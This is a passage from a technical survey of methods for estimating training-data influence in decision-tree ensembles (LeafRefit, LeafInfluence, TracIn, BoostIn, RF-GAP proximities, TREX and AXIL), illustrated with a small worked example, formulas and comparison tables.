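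Making the soft tree resemble a hard one brings back the original problem. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) divides the input of $\sigma$ by a "temperature". At a temperature of about 0.01, the gates are nearly hard, and the method "freezes" the soft tree by replacing them with yes-or-no tests on weighted sums of features. The slope of a gate at that temperature is 25 at its boundary but only about 0.005 when the weighted sum is 0.1 away from it. The derivatives are therefore close to zero almost everywhere and very large near the boundary. A closer approximation did give better estimates for the support vector machine, whose parameters move continuously.

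Freezing a tree can completely change its predictions if its gates are not already close to hard. In the soft tree above, the second leaf never gets more than 9/19 of any input, so the frozen tree would send every input to the first leaf and predict 0. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead keeps only the feature with the largest weight at each node. This produces an ordinary tree, but picking the largest weight is again a discrete choice, and a small change in the data can change which feature is picked.

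*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) keeps the splits hard throughout and trains them with a "straight-through operator", which computes gradients as if the splits were smooth. This lets the training algorithm optimise all the splits together instead of one at a time. However, these gradients are not the derivatives of the tree's actual output, which still jumps when an input crosses a threshold.

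Soft trees are a reasonable choice for someone who has not yet chosen a model and wants to use influence functions. If a bank already uses ordinary boosted trees, influence scores from a soft tree trained on the same data would explain a model that did not make the bank's decisions.

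## Estimating influence with the tree structure held fixed

An analyst can estimate influence in an ordinary tree ensemble without changing the model by holding the tree structure fixed, since the structure can change abruptly when training examples are reweighted. As long as every training example stays in its leaf, the leaf values vary smoothly with the examples' weights. The fixed-structure assumption is that removing training examples changes the leaf values but not the tree structure. Sharchilev and colleagues used this assumption to build two methods for boosted trees. LeafRefit recalculates the leaf values without an example, and LeafInfluence differentiates them with respect to the example's weight.

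Assuming a fixed structure saves computation, because searching for splits is often the slowest part of fitting a tree. Without this assumption, as Brophy and colleagues point out, the analyst would have to consider every way each tree's structure could change.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) also refits leaves, but does so to adapt boosted trees to new data. It updates the leaf values and keeps the splits, much like LightGBM's refit function. If an organisation updates its model this way, the structure stays fixed by design and LeafRefit describes the update exactly. The assumption of a fixed structure is in doubt only when the organisation would instead retrain the model from scratch.

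### LeafRefit and the cascade

For a single tree, LeafRefit removes the example from its leaf and averages the remaining targets. Without P6, T's leaf in the one-split tree contains the targets 4 and 8, so the prediction falls by 4/3, just as it does after retraining. LeafRefit gives zero for P3 because P3 is in the other leaf, but retraining without P3 changes the split and lowers the prediction by 16/3.

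Boosted trees take more work because each tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. LeafRefit goes through the trees in order. At each tree, it removes the example from its leaf, recalculates the loss derivatives of all the other examples from their changed predictions, and computes new leaf values. It then updates the predictions with these values before moving to the next tree.

Deleting an example changes the value of its leaf in the first tree, which changes the predictions for every other example in that leaf. In the second tree, those examples may be spread over many leaves, and the values of those leaves then change too. After a few trees, the deletion may have affected every prediction. Brophy and colleagues call this the cascade effect.

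The two-tree booster shows this. P3 never shares a leaf with T because the first tree splits on A, the second splits on B, and P3 and T differ in both features. The table shows the effect of deleting P3 when both splits are held fixed and the starting mean is recalculated along with the other values.

| Quantity | With P3 | Without P3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mean | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Prediction for P1 and P2 after tree 1 | 3.08 | 2.90 |
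| Prediction for P4 and T after tree 1 | 5.92 | 6.07 |
| Value of the B = 0 leaf in tree 2 | −1.01 | −0.98 |
| Final prediction for T | 4.90 | 5.09 |

P3 affects T partly through the starting mean and partly through P1 and P2. These two points share a leaf with P3 in the first tree and with T in the second, so P3 affects their predictions after the first tree and therefore the residuals that determine T's correction.

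### LeafInfluence

LeafInfluence replaces the deletion with a derivative, for which the fixed-structure assumption holds unless two splits tie.

Let $v_l$ be the value of leaf $l$ before the learning rate shrinks it. For example $j$, let $g_j$, $h_j$ and $k_j$ be the first, second and third derivatives of its loss with respect to its current prediction. Let $J_{ij}$ be the derivative of that prediction with respect to $w_i$, the weight of example $i$. When the leaf value is minus the sum of the first derivatives divided by the sum of the second, Sharchilev and colleagues show that

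$$\frac{\partial v_l}{\partial w_i} = -\,\frac{\mathbf{1}(i \in l)\,(g_i + h_i v_l) + \sum_{j \in l} w_j\,(h_j + k_j v_l)\,J_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in l} w_j h_j}$$

The first term in the numerator is the direct effect of example $i$, which is zero unless example $i$ is in the leaf. The sum is the cascade, the effect example $i$ has on the leaf by changing the predictions for the examples in that leaf. After each tree, we add the derivative of the tree's contribution to example $j$'s prediction to $J_{ij}$, and use the updated values for the next tree.

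For half the squared error, $h_j = 1$ and $k_j = 0$, and $-g_j$ is the residual $r_j$. With all weights equal to 1 and $n_l$ examples in the leaf, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\partial v_l}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\mathbf{1}(i \in l)\,(r_i - v_l) - \sum_{j \in l} J_{ij}}{n_l}$$

No tree precedes the one-split tree, so every $J_{ij}$ is zero. The estimated change from deleting P6 is then −8/9, whereas refitting gives −4/3. The estimate for deleting P3 is again zero.

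The derivative of the whole prediction is the sum of the derivatives of T's leaf values, each multiplied by the learning rate. Multiplying this sum by the derivative of T's loss with respect to the prediction gives the effect on the loss. The next table compares both methods with full retraining for the two-tree booster, again including the starting mean.

| Deleted example | True change for T | LeafRefit | LeafInfluence |
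|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.27 |
| P2 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| P3 | −0.70 | +0.19 | +0.14 |
| P4 | +3.00 | +0.83 | +0.47 |
| P5 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| P6 | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.60 |

LeafRefit is exact for four of the six deletions. It gets the sign wrong for P3 and is also wrong for P4, even though P4 shares a leaf with T in both trees and deleting it does not change the first split. Without P4, a second split on A leaves a squared error of 6.67 and a split on B leaves 7.63, so the second tree no longer uses B and the prediction for T jumps to 7.90. LeafRefit gives P4 and P6 effects of the same size, although the true effect of deleting P4 is more than three times as large.

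LeafInfluence shares these errors and introduces further error because it estimates the effect of deleting an example by extrapolating from a tiny change in that example's weight. But it is faster than LeafRefit, which has to recalculate the loss derivatives for every deleted example. LeafInfluence can compute the derivatives once, from the original model, and reuse them. It also handles all the training examples together using matrix operations.

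### Update sets

Most of the computation comes from the cascade, and many of the changes it passes on are negligible. Sharchilev and colleagues therefore define faster versions of both methods that track changed predictions only for some examples, called the update set, and treat the other predictions as unchanged.

The smallest choice, SinglePoint, uses an empty update set. It removes the deleted example from its own leaf in each tree and ignores all knock-on effects. A random forest would have no such effects, because no tree depends on another. In the two-tree booster, however, SinglePoint would miss P3's influence on T through P1 and P2.

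AllPoints, the largest choice, tracks every example and is therefore equivalent to the full method. TopKLeaves lies between the smallest and largest choices. At each tree, it sums the absolute prediction changes so far in each leaf and updates only the examples in the $k$ leaves with the largest totals. Sharchilev and colleagues justify this with a "snowball" effect, in which leaves that have already accumulated large changes tend to change most at the next step.

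Scoring every example takes time of order $TnC$, where $C$ is the size of the largest update set, $n$ is the number of examples and $T$ (in formulas for running time) is the number of trees. Strictly, TopKLeaves takes longer than this, since finding the leaves with the largest totals requires a pass over all $n$ examples. But adding up numbers takes much less computation than calculating derivatives, and one can estimate the totals from a random sample of the examples.

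### The test on the Adult data

Sharchilev and colleagues tested the approximations on the Adult census dataset with boosted trees from the CatBoost library. They drew 2,000 training examples whose removal changes the structure of the trees and 2,000 whose removal does not. For each test case, they ranked the examples by estimated influence and compared the ranking with a reference. They scored the top 100 places with NDCG@100, which gives more weight to higher places and equals 1 for a perfect match.

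The reference for LeafRefit was actual leave-one-out retraining. For LeafInfluence it was the derivative of the loss with respect to the example's weight.

| Update set | LeafRefit, same structure | LeafRefit, changed structure | LeafInfluence, same structure | LeafInfluence, changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinglePoint | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Top 1 leaf | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
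| Top 2 leaves | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Top 8 leaves | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Top 22 leaves | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Top 64 leaves (full method) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If deleting an example leaves every split in place, LeafRefit does the same calculation as retraining, so a score of 1.00 mainly confirms that the software works. The score of 0.10 is more informative because it stays the same from the crudest version to the most thorough, which means that tracking the cascade more carefully doesn't help once the structure has changed.

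Sharchilev and colleagues correctly conclude that LeafInfluence is more robust than LeafRefit in approximating its reference. But that reference is the quantity LeafInfluence computes exactly, and it ignores structural change by definition. In the six-point example, LeafInfluence would also get a perfect score for the one-split tree, even though it assigns zero influence to the example whose removal matters most. This test therefore gives users no reason to prefer LeafInfluence if they want to know what removing an example would do.

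The two groups were the same size by design, so the test also doesn't measure how common structural changes are. The middle rows are more useful in practice. Eight of the 64 leaves were enough to recover most of the full ranking, while ignoring the cascade entirely recovered much less.

### Flipped labels and a biased hospital dataset

Even a poor estimate of leave-one-out retraining can help find bad data. In another experiment, Sharchilev and colleagues flipped the labels of 3,500 or 4,000 training examples in each of three datasets. Ranking examples by their average influence on the test cases located the flipped labels almost as well as a purpose-built detector, which looked for examples with labels to which the model assigned a low probability.

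They then took the 50 test cases that the flipped labels had harmed most. For each one, they removed the training examples with the most harmful scores in batches of 50 and measured the loss after each batch. These removals targeted the problem cases much better than removals based on the general noise detector or the ranking from leave-one-out retraining. All the update sets repaired the chosen case about equally well, but on two of the three datasets the small ones made the model worse on the rest of the test set. Update sets with eight or more leaves avoided this damage. This experiment is better evidence for the methods than the Adult rankings because it measures how predictions change after the removals.

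The hospital experiment adapts Koh and Liang's, using the same data but introducing a different bias. Of the 1,853 patients aged 40 to 50, 169 had been readmitted. Sharchilev and colleagues removed 152 of them from the training data, which cut the readmission rate in this age group from 9% to 1% but the overall rate only from 10.7% to 10.0%. They then estimated how the remaining training patients affected the loss on test patients in the same age group, sampling up to 100 from each of four groups.

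| Training patients | LeafRefit | LeafInfluence |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 to 50, readmitted | −0.384 | −0.511 |
| Aged 40 to 50, not readmitted | 0.146 | 0.010 |
| Other ages, readmitted | 0.124 | −0.011 |
| Other ages, not readmitted | 0.137 | 0.001 |

A negative LeafRefit score means that removing a patient would raise the loss, and a negative LeafInfluence score means that giving the patient more weight would lower it. Both methods picked out the 17 readmitted patients left in the age group, so an analyst looking for the source of the errors would have learned which kind of patient the data lacked. The result held for every update set, including SinglePoint.

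Sharchilev and colleagues also read the second row as evidence that removing patients of the same age who were not readmitted would help. The LeafRefit scores hardly support this, because they are nearly as high for patients of other ages. They also exceed the LeafInfluence scores by about 0.13 in all four groups, which suggests a shift common to every deletion rather than anything about these patients. LeafInfluence separates the groups, but its score of 0.010 is much smaller in magnitude than −0.511. This test compares the scores with what the researchers expected, whereas the test with flipped labels compared them with retrained models.

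### When the structure stays fixed

A split stays the same after a deletion if it still scores better than every alternative. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025), which studies how to add and delete data without retraining, expresses this as a minimum distance between the best threshold and its nearest competitor. This minimum grows with the share of the data that changes. Considering fewer candidate thresholds spaces them further apart, so the chosen split is more likely to stay the best.

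Deleting one row can break the condition even in a large table. *KellyBoost* (2026) trains boosted trees to divide money among investments. Deleting one row out of several thousand, about 0.02% of the data, moved the recommended share of an investment by several percentage points, although neighbouring rows contained almost the same information. *KellyBoost* attributes this to nearly tied splits, whose effects compounded through the later trees. For such a model, LeafRefit would miss the main effect of the deletion.

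There is more encouraging evidence from a relative of the random forest. Tang, Levina and Zhu (2025), in *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+*, replace the leaf averages in each tree of a forest with a penalised linear regression, which uses the tree's splits as some of its inputs. With the splits frozen, classical formulas for deleting a case from a regression give the new coefficients without refitting. (For an ordinary leaf, these formulas amount to the curvature correction, which makes the estimate for P6 exact.)

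Tang and colleagues call the result "not a true LOO estimate", but in simulations it agreed strongly with refitting everything, including the trees. They also altered one target among 240 training examples to create an outlier. When the shift was at least three standard deviations, the outlier almost always received the highest influence score, though an outlier that large is easy to detect. Forests may suit the fixed-structure assumption better than boosted trees do, because a changed split in one tree does not affect the others and averaging over many trees dilutes it.

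Some newer work builds the assumption into the definition of the score. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates Shapley values for training examples but gives credit only to those that reach the same parent node as the target case in a tree trained once on all the data. This greatly reduces the number of subsets to retrain on, and it rules out in advance any effect that, like P3's, comes from outside the node.

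### TracIn

Influence functions and LeafInfluence both estimate how a finished model would respond to a change in the training data. TracIn instead tracks the loss on the target case during training and attributes each change to the training example that caused it. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* for models that learn by gradient descent, such as neural networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that, unlike earlier methods, it does not define influence by a change to the training set.

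Suppose first that training uses one example per step. At step $t$ it uses example $i_t$ and moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The ideal TracIn score of example $i$ is the total reduction in the target's loss over the steps that used it:

$$\sum_{t:\, i_t = i} \big[L_T(\theta_t) - L_T(\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

The scores of all the examples add up to the loss before training minus the loss after it. This resembles Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes TracIn as the equivalent of that method for training examples.

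The constant model, which predicts one number $\theta$ for every case, illustrates this. The loss is half the squared error, T's true target is 5, $\theta$ starts at 0, and the step size is 1/2, so each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the target of the example in use. A step on P6 moves $\theta$ from 0 to 5 and lowers T's loss from 12.5 to 0. A step on P3 then moves $\theta$ to 4 and raises the loss to 0.5. P6's score is therefore 12.5 and P3's is −0.5, which add up to the total reduction of 12.

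But if training uses P3 first, $\theta$ moves to 1.5 and then to 5.75, and the scores become 6.4 for P3 and 5.8 for P6. An example's score can therefore depend heavily on when training uses it.

The ideal version is impractical, because it requires knowing the target case during training and because training normally uses examples in batches. Pruthi and colleagues therefore make two approximations. The first replaces the change in loss at each step with its linear approximation, the step size times the dot product of two gradients. For small steps this works well, and in a test on handwritten digits its correlation with the actual changes was 0.978. (In the example above the steps are far too large: the approximation gives P6 a score of 25 instead of 12.5.) The second approximation uses only a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

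$$\mathrm{TracIn}(i) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L_i(\theta_c) \cdot \nabla L_T(\theta_c)$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the set of parameters at checkpoint $c$, and $\eta_c$ is the step size. An example with a positive score is a proponent. The formula treats every example as though training had used it at each checkpoint, so the order of the examples no longer matters. But a few checkpoints can miss much of what happened during training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a possible source of inaccuracy. Pruthi and colleagues got better results from checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly than from evenly spaced ones, since the gradients become very small late in training.

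TracIn needs only first derivatives, so it doesn't invert a Hessian, and it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. To test it, Pruthi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and ranked each training image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions, which they calculated for the last layer only.

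They also argue that tracing is better than removal when the data contain near-copies. Deleting one copy may have no effect because the other takes its place, even though the two together matter a great deal. This is a good reason to use TracIn to find out where a model learned something, but not to predict the effect of deleting a record, since that effect depends on whether the data contain a copy.

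### BoostIn

Gradient boosting is also a form of gradient descent, except that each step adds a tree instead of adjusting a fixed list of parameters. Brophy and colleagues use this to adapt TracIn to boosted trees, and call the result BoostIn. The partial ensembles after one tree, two trees and so on serve as the checkpoints. These checkpoints fit TracIn's assumptions better than a neural network's do, because each tree uses every training example once, all at the same time, so the order of the examples doesn't matter.

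BoostIn also holds the structure fixed. At each tree, it checks whether training example $i$ and the target case share a leaf. If they do not, the tree adds nothing to the example's score. If they do, the tree adds

$$\ell'\big(y_T, f_t(x_T)\big)\;\eta\;\frac{g_i + h_i v_l}{\sum_{j \in l} h_j}$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the target's loss with respect to its prediction. The fraction is the direct term from the LeafInfluence formula with its sign reversed, so it approximates the effect of deleting the example on the leaf value. (An optional penalty on large leaf values would add a constant to the denominator.) BoostIn leaves out the cascade completely.

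The table gives the scores for T in the two-tree booster, where the true target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error.

| Example | From tree 1 | From tree 2 | BoostIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P4 | 0.509 | 0.002 | 0.511 |
| P5 | −0.102 | 0 | −0.102 |
| P6 | −0.407 | 0 | −0.407 |

Nearly all the credit comes from the first tree. After that tree, the prediction for T was 5.92, well above 5, and P4 was a proponent because its low target held the prediction down. After the second tree, the prediction was 4.90, so close to 5 that the derivative of the loss was almost zero.

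This is the main difference from the SinglePoint version of LeafInfluence, which also ignores the cascade but multiplies the total change by the derivative of the final loss. Neither choice is always better. Full LeafInfluence makes P4 a weak opponent of the final prediction, since 4.90 is slightly too low and removing P4 would raise it. Retraining without P4 overshoots to 7.90, so BoostIn has the right sign for P4, but it has the wrong sign for P6. Deleting P6 lowers the prediction to 4.07 and raises the loss, so P6 is a proponent, as LeafInfluence indicates.

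The scores in each column of the table add up to zero. This always happens when there is no penalty on leaf values, because the formula compares each example with the average of its leaf. BoostIn scores only rank the examples against one another, whereas TracIn's ideal scores divide up the total reduction in loss, so they can show that the training data as a whole helped.

### Running costs

For each training example, BoostIn makes one simple calculation per tree, so scoring all $n$ examples for one prediction takes time of order $Tn$ with $T$ trees. Brophy and colleagues give LeafInfluence's running time as order $Tn^2$ for a single example and $Tn^3$ for all of them. With 100 trees and 10,000 examples, these formulas give a million operations for BoostIn and $10^{14}$ for LeafInfluence to score every example.

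Sharchilev and colleagues had given a lower figure for LeafInfluence, $Tn^2$ operations for all the examples together. A direct count supports this figure, since for each deleted example LeafInfluence makes one pass per tree over the $n$ predictions that may have changed, or $Tn$ operations in total. Even at the lower figure, LeafInfluence would need $10^{10}$ operations in the same case, 10,000 times as many as BoostIn.

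In experiments by Brophy and colleagues on the smaller of their 22 datasets, BoostIn was more than four orders of magnitude faster than LeafInfluence. LeafInfluence was only slightly faster than LeafRefit, and both took longer than retraining the whole model once for every training example. Part of the reason may be that retraining runs on heavily optimised libraries. But on datasets of that size, an analyst who has time to run LeafInfluence also has time to retrain, and retraining doesn't need the fixed-structure assumption.

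## Tree predictions as weighted sums of training labels

LeafRefit and LeafInfluence estimate the effect of removing a training example, and they must assume that the trees' structure stays fixed. Identifying the training examples behind a prediction does not require this assumption. A regression tree predicts the average label (or target) of the training examples in one leaf, so anyone with the tree and the training data can list those examples and their weights.

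A tree's prediction is a weighted sum of training labels, which is the best argument against the claim that trees resist example-based explanation. Most models provide no such weights. A tree's weights are exact and can be computed without derivatives or retraining. Random forests and boosted trees with squared error have similar weights.

### Forests as weighted neighbours

A forest averages its trees, so its weights are the averages of the trees' weights. The only complication is that each tree grows on a bootstrap sample, which can contain a training example several times or not at all. Let $c_i(t)$ be the number of times that tree $t$'s sample contains example $i$, and let $m_t(x)$ be the number of draws, counting repeats, that land in the same leaf as the input $x$. With $s$ trees, the weight of example $i$ is

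$$w_i(x) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{t=1}^{s} \frac{c_i(t)\,\mathbf{1}(i \text{ shares } x\text{'s leaf in tree } t)}{m_t(x)}$$

*Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (Li, Rosaler and colleagues, 2024) describes the forest as an adaptive, weighted nearest-neighbour rule. The forest learns from the labels how many neighbours to use and how to measure distance, so a feature that never helps predict the label has little effect on which examples count as neighbours.

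A forest of two one-split trees, grown on samples of the six points, illustrates the formula.

| Tree | Examples drawn | Split | Draws in T's leaf | Output for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1, P2, P4, P5, P5, P6 | B | P1, P2, P4 | 2 |
| 2 | P1, P3, P3, P4, P6, P6 | A | P4, P6, P6 | 8 |

The forest predicts 5 for T. P1 and P2 have weight 1/6 each, P4 and P6 have weight 1/3 each, and P3 and P5 have weight zero. The weighted sum is 2/6 + 4/3 + 10/3 = 5.

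The weights also show how much the neighbours' labels vary. In this forest, two-thirds of the weight is on labels of 4 or less and the other third is on a label of 10, so the weighted median is 4 even though the mean is 5. Li and colleagues use such weights to estimate a range for the trading volume of US corporate bonds. Many of these bonds trade too rarely for their own history to be a good guide, so the estimates have to rely on similar bonds. In *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025) build prediction intervals from the forest's errors on the nearest training examples and find that about 200 neighbours are generally enough.

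The full list of neighbours can be unwieldy as an explanation. Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson cite a regression problem in which about 15% of the neighbours contributed to a prediction. In a table with 100,000 rows, that share would be 15,000 examples.

### Breiman's proximities and RF-GAP

Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, defined the proximity of two examples as the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. Researchers have used this measure for years to visualize data, fill in missing values and find outliers. Proximities do not give the forest's weights, although it seems as if they should.

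In the two-tree forest, T shares a leaf with P4 in both trees and with P1, P2, P5 and P6 in one tree each. The proximities are therefore 1 for P4, 1/2 for those four and 0 for P3. Dividing them by their total of 3 and using them as weights gives a prediction of 28/6, or about 4.67, instead of 5. The second tree adds to P5's proximity although its sample did not contain P5, and it counts P6 only once although P6 was drawn twice. Breiman's definition also does not account for leaf size. An example determines half the value of a leaf with two examples and 1% of the value of a leaf with 100, but sharing either leaf with T adds the same amount to its proximity.

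Classification forests usually grow each tree until every leaf contains a single class, so two examples from different classes can never share a leaf in a tree that trained on both. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, show that this makes Breiman's proximities exaggerate the separation between classes. On the Sonar dataset, the forest misclassified about 16% of the examples when it used only trees that had not trained on them, yet a straight line could almost separate the two classes on a map based on Breiman's proximities.

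One popular R package instead uses only trees for which both examples are "out-of-bag", meaning the tree's sample contained neither. This removes the exaggeration but also discards the examples that determined the leaf values.

To explain the prediction for example $i$, Rhodes, Cutler and Moon define the RF-GAP proximity $p(i,j)$ as the weight $w_j(x_i)$ from the formula above, averaged over the set $S_i$ of trees for which $i$ is out-of-bag instead of over all $s$ trees. In each of these trees, $j$ gets weight only if it is in the tree's sample, whereas $i$ is not.

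The 2022 definition leaves the counts $c_j(t)$ implicit, and Li and colleagues write them out. Without the counts, P4 and P6 would have equal weight in the second tree, and its output for T would be 7 instead of 8.

For regression, summing $p(i,j)\,y_j$ over $j$, where $y_j$ is the label of $j$, gives the forest's out-of-bag prediction for $i$, because the sum is the mean label in $i$'s leaf, averaged over the trees in $S_i$. P5, for example, is out-of-bag only in the second tree, so its RF-GAP proximities are 1/3 to P4 and 2/3 to P6, and its out-of-bag prediction is 8. A new case such as T is out-of-bag in every tree, so the formula reduces to the forest's own weights.

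The proof for classification needs the additional assumption that every leaf contains a single class. Suppose that two of three trees send an animal to leaves that are 60% cats and 40% dogs, while the third sends it to a leaf with only dogs. The forest predicts "cat" by a majority vote of two to one. But the weighted sum of the training labels is higher for "dog", by 0.6 to 0.4, because it includes the minority labels that the trees' votes discard.

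Rhodes and colleagues compared the forest's error rate with that of a proximity-weighted vote of the training labels on 19 datasets. With RF-GAP the two were almost identical, and they attribute the small differences to randomly broken ties. With Breiman's proximities, the vote's error on the training data was usually much lower than the forest's out-of-bag error, by 14.5 percentage points on Sonar. RF-GAP also filled in missing values more accurately than the other proximities in almost every comparison.

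### Prototypes and similar cases from a forest

An analyst can use a similarity measure that matches the forest to find the kinds of explanatory example that usually depend on an arbitrary distance. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses RF-GAP to find four kinds of example, with one minus the proximity as the distance.

One of their methods finds prototypes by picking the training example with the highest total proximity to its nearest neighbours of the same class. It then removes that example and its neighbours from the data and repeats the search. The method finds criticisms by computing each example's average proximity to the training set, subtracting its average proximity to the prototypes, and picking the examples with the largest difference. These examples lie in parts of the data that the prototypes do not cover.

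The other two formats concern a single case. The counterfactual is the nearest training example with a different label. The semi-factual is the most distant one with the same label, and it supports "even if" explanations. For example, a bank could show a rejected applicant that it also rejected someone with a higher income and a better credit score. The counterfactual and the semi-factual are both real rows of the table, so they cannot contain impossible combinations of features.

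Proximities suit prototypes better than semi-factuals or counterfactuals. Most pairs of training examples never share a leaf, so their proximity is 0 and their distance is 1. Many examples with the same label will tie as the most distant, which makes the choice of semi-factual arbitrary. Counterfactuals have a similar problem when the forest is confident. If every leaf contains a single class and all the trees agree on the case, every example from another class has zero proximity to it, so they all tie as the nearest.

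### Representer points

The weights on training labels are harder to find for a boosted ensemble, because each tree after the first averages residuals instead of labels. One workaround is to replace the ensemble with a model whose predictions are easy to write as a sum over training examples.

Suppose that a model is linear in some representation $\phi(x)$ of its input, so that $f(x) = \psi \cdot \phi(x)$, and that training minimises

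$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert\psi\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive penalty on large parameters. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

$$\psi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,\phi(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)}{\partial f(x_i)}$$

The prediction for any input is then

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)\big)$$

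This is a simple case of a representer theorem. Each term, called a representer value, multiplies example $i$'s weight $\alpha_i$, which is the same for every prediction, by the example's similarity to the input. The similarity function $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)$ is called a kernel. With squared error, $\alpha_i$ is the residual of example $i$ divided by $\lambda n$, so the examples that the model fits worst have the largest weights.

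Yeh et al. (2018) applied this idea to neural networks by treating all the layers except the last as a fixed representation. *TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) did the same for tree ensembles. The theorem does not apply to the ensemble itself because it requires a space of models in which the sum of any two members is also a member. Adding two ensembles of 100 trees gives an ensemble of 200, so ensembles with a fixed number of trees do not form such a space.

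### Tree kernels and TREX

Brophy and Lowd consider three representations of an input, all based on the leaves it reaches. LeafPath has one entry for every leaf in the ensemble, equal to 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. TreeOutput lists the value that each tree outputs. LeafOutput has the same layout as LeafPath, but with the leaf's value in place of each 1. The table shows all three for T in the two-tree booster, with the leaves in the order A = 0, A = 1, B = 0, B = 1.

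| Kernel | Representation of T | Similarity to P1 and P2 | To P3 | To P4 | To P5 and P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeafPath | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| TreeOutput | (1.42, −1.01) | −0.98 | −3.03 | 3.03 | 0.98 |
| LeafOutput | (0, 1.42, −1.01, 0) | 1.03 | 0 | 3.03 | 2.01 |

With TreeOutput, two inputs can count as similar even if they never share a leaf, as long as the trees' outputs for them are similar. LeafPath and LeafOutput require a shared leaf. Brophy and Lowd mostly use LeafOutput, which reproduced the ensemble's predictions better than LeafPath.

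TREX then uses one of these representations to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the ensemble. The surrogate is either a logistic regression or a support vector machine. In the 2020 version, its training labels are the classes the ensemble predicts, not the true ones. The support vector machine gives most training examples a weight of zero, which makes its explanations shorter.

One of the tests used Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. None of the 395 people under 18 in the training data earned that much. Brophy and Lowd kept 98 of them and changed the labels of 83 to the higher income class. The ensemble then wrongly predicted that 17-year-olds in the test set earned more than $50,000. For one such error, TREX showed a cluster of very similar training examples that together contributed heavily to the wrong prediction. The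 cluster contained 97 of the 98 people under 18.

### What the surrogate costs

With any of the three representations, a linear model can reproduce the sum of the trees exactly. With LeafOutput, for instance, it does so when every parameter is 1. But training instead chooses parameters that minimise a separate penalised loss, so the surrogate's predictions differ from the ensemble's.

On four datasets, the logistic surrogate's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.995 with the ensemble's. For the support vector machine, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.98. A nearest-neighbour model with the same kernel did clearly worse, at 0.60 to 0.91, so learning the weights $\alpha_i$ helps.

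A squared-error version of the surrogate can be fitted to the two-tree booster by hand. The representer values for T below use the LeafPath kernel, the booster's predictions as training labels, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer value | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 4.40 |

The surrogate predicts 4.40 for T, while the booster predicts 4.90. Weakening the penalty by reducing $\lambda$ to 0.01 improves fidelity, bringing the surrogate's prediction to 4.85. However, close predictions do not guarantee correct attributions. P5 and P6 have the same features, so the booster makes the same prediction for both, and a surrogate trained on those predictions cannot reflect the difference between their labels. P3 scores zero because it shares no leaf with T, even though it indirectly affects the booster's prediction.

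In the later version of TREX, Brophy and colleagues replaced each 1 in the LeafPath representation with 1 divided by the number of training examples in the leaf. To score an example's influence on the loss, they subtract its representer value from the surrogate's prediction and measure how the loss changes. This keeps every other term fixed, whereas refitting would change them. In the table above, subtracting P4's value lowers the prediction for T from 4.40 to 2.73, but deleting P4 and retraining the booster raises the prediction by 3.

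Brophy and colleagues also test TreeSim, a simpler score that omits the surrogate. It is the kernel similarity between a training example and the target case, positive if their labels match and negative otherwise.

### AXIL: exact weights for squared-error boosting

Boosting with squared error doesn't need a surrogate. In *AXIL*, Geertsema and Lu (2023) write each of the ensemble's own predictions as an exact weighted sum of the training labels. The 2026 version of the paper also gives a fast way to compute the weights for one prediction.

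Let $y$ be the list of all $N$ training labels, and let $\hat y_t$ be the list of predictions for the training examples after $t$ trees. Let $W_t$ be the operation that replaces each example's value with the average over its leaf in tree $t$. With learning rate $\eta$, the boosting update for squared error is

$$\hat y_t = \hat y_{t-1} + \eta\,W_t\,(y - \hat y_{t-1})$$

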